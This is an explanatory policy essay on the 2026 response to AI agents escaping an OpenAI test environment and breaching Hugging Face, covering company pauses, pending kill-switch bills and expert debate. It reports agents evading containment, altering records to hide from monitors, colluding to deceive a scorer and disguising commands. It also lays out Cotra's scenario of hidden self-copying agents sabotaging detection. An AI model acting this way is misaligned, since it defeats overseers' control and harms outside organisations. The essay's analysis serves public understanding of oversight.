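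The two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of one doubling, and OpenAI lost less than that because much of its other work continued. The pauses therefore did little to slow AI progress, but they served their purpose of giving engineers time to find and repair faults before the agents ran again. They were also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepts such costs and delays while its rivals keep training is responding to more than public relations, though OpenAI also had lawsuits and regulators to fear.

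Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the five. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of a test result, without waiting for the model to harm anybody. In June, by contrast, its staff had let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert.

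After Amodei published his essay in September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Such evaluators could spot problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But Amodei mainly proposed slowing the growth of capabilities, which evaluator access doesn't do by itself.

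### Introduced, signed, binding and in force

Governments made many announcements in the same months, and the stages of lawmaking are easy to confuse. A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, a signed agreement may be voluntary, and a binding law may not apply until a later date.

| Measure | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee since 23 July | Only if enacted |
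| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since 23 July, while one sponsor rewrites it | Only if enacted |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The Senate blocked it in September | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before both houses since September | Only if enacted |
| White House accord | Six technology executives and President Trump signed it in September | No |
| Federal practices for AI incidents | In use since October | No |
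| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, from then on |

Both binding laws in the table predate the breach. The strongest commitment AI developers have made at the federal level since July is the accord, which relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

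*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Three senators had their own plans, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that their colleagues expected none of the plans to advance. Eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone.

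Much of the delay comes from a dispute over who should regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new duties in those areas. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed the change, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Both accept that the largest developers need oversight. People who fully agree about a danger can still spend months arguing over the remedy, which adds to the reaction lag just as disbelief would.

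The elections of 3 November may break the deadlock or make it worse. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress meets in January. Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and he has resisted measures that could hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of an AI bill, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

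The executive branch can act more quickly because it can use powers it already has. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither step limits what developers may do, though the channel could help the two governments warn each other sooner.

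The fastest binding action of the year came in June, before the breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

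That episode suggests that officials can react within weeks to a test result alone, if they have a law to use. But the law they used was written for another purpose, so American customers lost a product that nobody had meant to take from them.

### Whether the Kill Switch Act would cover the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Under the bill, large AI companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security would have specific authority to order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it disobeyed, it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

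*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face breach. This is doubtful because OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking skills when they escaped, and the bill's draft, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

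A lawyer for the government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the test ended when the agents got out and began running commands on another company's servers. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyer could argue that the agents were still working on their test exercises and that the exclusion applies wherever they went. A court would have to decide, and waiting for its ruling would make an emergency order less useful.

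The bill's coverage of companies and models is also a problem. The bill applies to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. One of the models in the breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Even a commercial model may fall outside the bill in its first year on the market if the revenue test applies to each model separately, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could fix this, since the draft requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. The draft has no similar requirement for the definition of a covered incident.

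Without the testing exclusion, the breach would probably qualify. It did not reach the draft's damage threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, but an incident can also qualify if a system hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and the agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. In this respect the bill is broader than California's SB 53, under which most reportable incidents involve death, injury or very large losses.

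The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a company that had to report every success would either flood the department with reports or test less. Congress could keep the exclusion and add one sentence ending it when a system reaches any computer its operator hasn't authorised it to use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed coverage among the matters to watch in late November, so the problem was public knowledge by then.

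The June episode with Anthropic's models would not clearly qualify either, because researchers had found a way around a safeguard, but the emergency power requires that a covered incident has already occurred. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if that activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could use that power to stop a dangerous internal test before anything went wrong, but it would be difficult to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Even OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew what their agents were doing in June, saw no reason to stop them.

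Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the whole debate about kill switches. He says that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring. OpenAI's experience in July mostly supports him. The company took weeks to discover that the agents were its own, then blocked the test in less than a day. But a legal duty to be able to shut a model down would also have been of some use, because OpenAI needed another nine days to find and stop the last saved version.

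### The reaction lag so far

On 4 December, 134 days after the two House bills appeared on 23 July, AP reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Over those 134 days, the length of task that AI agents can complete would have grown a little more than twofold if it doubled every four months, or almost threefold if it doubled every 89 days, METR's faster estimate.

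The lag will be longer by the time any rule works. Suppose the new Congress passed the Kill Switch Act on its first day, 3 January 2027, and the president signed it at once. The department would then have 90 days to write the rules that require a shutdown capability. If it took all 90, the rules would arrive on 3 April, 254 days after the bill's introduction. By then, the length of the tasks agents can handle would have doubled a little more than twice, from one hour in July to about four, for example.

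For regulation, 134 days is not unusual. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took about seventeen months to pass a law that nearly everyone wanted. After Chernobyl, the members of the IAEA took 153 days to adopt two conventions, even though they had an established institution and draft guidelines to work from. The response to the 2026 incidents was quick by comparison, and much faster than the response to asbestos. It produced two detailed bills within three days, a signed accord within ten weeks and federal guidance on AI incidents within three months.

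Both assessments are correct because they judge speed by different standards. Which one matters depends on how much time remains before AI systems can defeat serious containment, and nobody has measured that. An AI law in 2027 or 2028 would come in good time if those systems are five years away, but if they are eight months away, Congress would be late even if it passed a law in record time.

Task length is also only a proxy for danger, and defences improved over the same months. A company that doubled its monitoring while its agents' abilities doubled might be at no greater risk than before.

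### Whether similar incidents happened again

A response to an incident should make the next one rarer, smaller or easier to catch. OpenAI's first response had mixed results by this standard.

On 20 September, another model reached the internet from a research environment through a configuration error, an ordinary fault of the kind that the company's new security protocols were supposed to find. The company had blocked the test that led to the earlier breach two months before, and had announced the protocols about a month before.

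OpenAI detected the September incident much faster than it had detected its agents' activity in the spring. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident, so the company seems to have noticed and acted that same day. In the spring, its agents had reached the internet 55 days before it identified them as the intruders at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it contained the September incident, and the access was limited. One case can't establish a trend, and the model may have been clumsier or unluckier than the agents in July. Still, a faster response is what we would expect to see in the first months after a company successfully learned from an incident.

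Before resuming training, OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. By the company's account, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers have since issued a corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

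OpenAI also reported that the exercise had revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the difficulty might not stop agents like those in July, which put days of collective effort into their break-in. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that an earlier review had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

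Other figures from the autumn may not be evidence that incidents recurred. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The company had by then started to search its records and publish what it found, so some of the events may have happened before July. To judge whether incidents have become more frequent, a researcher would need the date of each event and the number of hours agents were running, and OpenAI has published neither for the full set.

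### Whether it would have happened anyway

Politicians and companies have reason to present their plans either as a response to the news or as something they intended all along, and the dates help to show which is true.

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act drafted it before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach, although they introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement and mentioned the breach when they did. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The early drafting also explains why the bill fits the breach so poorly, since the sponsors were thinking of products that companies sell and the danger appeared in a laboratory.

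The FRONTIER Act has even earlier origins, in a broader draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on 4 June. Only some of its sponsors mentioned the breach. In the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin cites an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, while Obernolte's statement is about keeping pace with innovation. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also began before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

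The breach drew attention to existing proposals, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said that the continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Despite this attention, the bill was still in committee at the end of November and had not received a vote.

Some later proposals are easier to attribute to the incidents because they deal specifically with agents that break into computers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would let victims sue the operators and developers of such agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for tracking agents and revoking their access. Neither bill is law. In November, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, find out what happened and advise Congress. A standing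 group with the right contacts could save days after the next incident.

OpenAI's pauses have the clearest link to the incidents. The company stopped risky research runs immediately after the July breach and stopped training after the September escape, and both times it worked on the weaknesses the agents had used. It is hard to believe that it halted its most valuable work in those weeks by coincidence. Yet OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach and were part of a general tightening of standards for more capable models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That may be truer of the new protocols than of the pause. OpenAI also had an incentive to say so, because a company looks more responsible if its caution seems planned.

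The elections are the weakest case. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity prices and water use. Voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres on the same day. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but without answers to the same question from before July, we can't tell whether the breach changed anyone's mind.

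The Indian Express reports that the agent incidents have led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise some of their assumptions. Unlike Amodei and Hassabis, the two had been among the best-known sceptics, and they had argued in 2025 that whether AI stayed under control would depend largely on the institutions using it. They now say that companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments.

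### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the breach, thinks people may not get another warning this clear. Six months earlier, the best-known cases of cheating by AI agents involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days on a plan to deceive an automatic scorer. If the next six months bring another jump that large, she expects agents to be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, unnoticed and without permission.

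She then describes a gradual loss of control. The hidden agents interfere with the systems that should detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company's staff hand over more of their work to AI, including developing the next model and securing the network, until the hidden group influences everything the company does. All of this would happen without a break-in at another firm to alert the public.

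She argues that a warning might not come. The July agents left such clear traces because they were trying to fool a scorer and took little trouble to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained commands disguised as other commands, a trick aimed at the scorer that would also mislead a human reader. Agents trying to hide from human investigators could use the same trick more carefully. An AI company could also play down what it found.

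Cotra doubts that better sandboxes will be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes. She wants researchers to learn how to train models that aren't inclined to cheat, and she wants common rules enforced on every developer. Six months from her interview is early March 2027, about a month before rules under the Kill Switch Act would be due at the earliest.

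Each step in this account could fail. A hidden group of agents needs computing power, and a company that audits how its processors are used might notice the loss. A few agents refused to take part in the July attack, and newer models might go further and report the group instead of joining it. Cotra's forecast of six months is a personal judgement, not based on a measured trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the same evidence differently. They note that the agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them, that people could intervene, and that there is little sign so far of agents with lasting goals of their own. They recommend better security to address poor containment and better training to address badly specified objectives. In their view, the case for slowing AI development would become much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them. They also want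 companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, including during internal tests, so that neglecting basic precautions becomes expensive.

Their account does not fit well with one of the investigation's findings, that some agents agreed to fail their own tasks so that the others could learn from the attempt. An agent pursuing only its own assignment would have had no reason to do this. The agents may have been imitating human teamwork, and the habit might disappear with the next round of training. But an agent that works for a group beyond its own task is closer to having a lasting goal than that account allows.

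Other critics think the language used in the debate goes beyond the facts. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" imply an intention that the behaviour may not show. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, says companies describe AI as autonomous when a harm is spectacular and as a misused tool when the harm is ordinary, and pass responsibility to somebody else in both cases, which she calls "responsibility laundering". She adds that if people think only developers can understand their systems, developers also get to decide what counts as a risk.

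Molnar's objection is about who gains from the alarm, but a company can gain from a justified alarm. Her point about authority is harder to answer because OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators studied. Giving evaluators permanent access would partly solve this problem, provided they can publish without the company's approval.

The events of November suggest that the next warning sign may be hard to interpret. Outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within a short time, and many people connected them with fears about AI and cyberattacks. Clayton said officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. If he is right, ordinary failures strengthened the demand for AI oversight. An attack by AI agents could begin with similar outages, and officials would need time to tell the difference.

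The autumn's evidence doesn't settle the dispute between Cotra and her critics. The September escape used a configuration error, which fits the view that companies simply need to do basic security properly. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences during the September pause found previously unknown flaws, which fits Cotra's view that hardening sandboxes won't keep up with agents, but those agents had been told to break out. A more telling case would be an agent that escaped, without being asked to try, from an environment its developer had seriously tried to secure.
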